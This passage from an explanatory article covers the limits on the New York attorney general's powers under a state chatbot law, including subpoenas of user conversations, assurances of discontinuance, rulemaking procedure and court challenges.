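The chatbot's users have less protection than the company. The attorney general could subpoena their conversations from the company, and neither section 63(12) nor section 349 requires the office to tell them. Users who weren't told would have to rely on the company to object for them. Federal law may require a warrant for the contents of some stored messages, but how it applies to chatbot conversations is unsettled.

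### What else limits the attorney general?

A company that receives a subpoena can ask a state judge to quash (cancel) or narrow it. It can also refuse to comply, and the attorney general must then ask a court to enforce the subpoena. State judges usually side with her if the demand is reasonably related to a legitimate investigation, so a challenge is more likely to succeed when the subpoena demands too much.

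Only a court can impose the chatbot law's penalties or order a company to destroy an algorithm. But many cases never reach a court, because the Executive Law lets the attorney general accept a company's written promise to stop, called an assurance of discontinuance, instead of suing. A judge doesn't have to approve it. If the company later breaks its promise, that counts as initial proof that it broke the law, which the company then has to rebut. A company might therefore agree to remove a lawful feature without a court ever considering whether the attorney general was right.

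Adding a restricted feature takes longer because New York agencies must ordinarily publish a proposed rule and accept public comments for at least 60 days, although they can adopt temporary rules in an emergency. The chatbot law lets the office begin this process before the law takes effect. Anyone affected by a final rule can challenge it in court. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. The attorney general has a better defense than the health board had because the chatbot law expressly allows her to add features, but a rule against friendly voices could still be vulnerable to the same objection.
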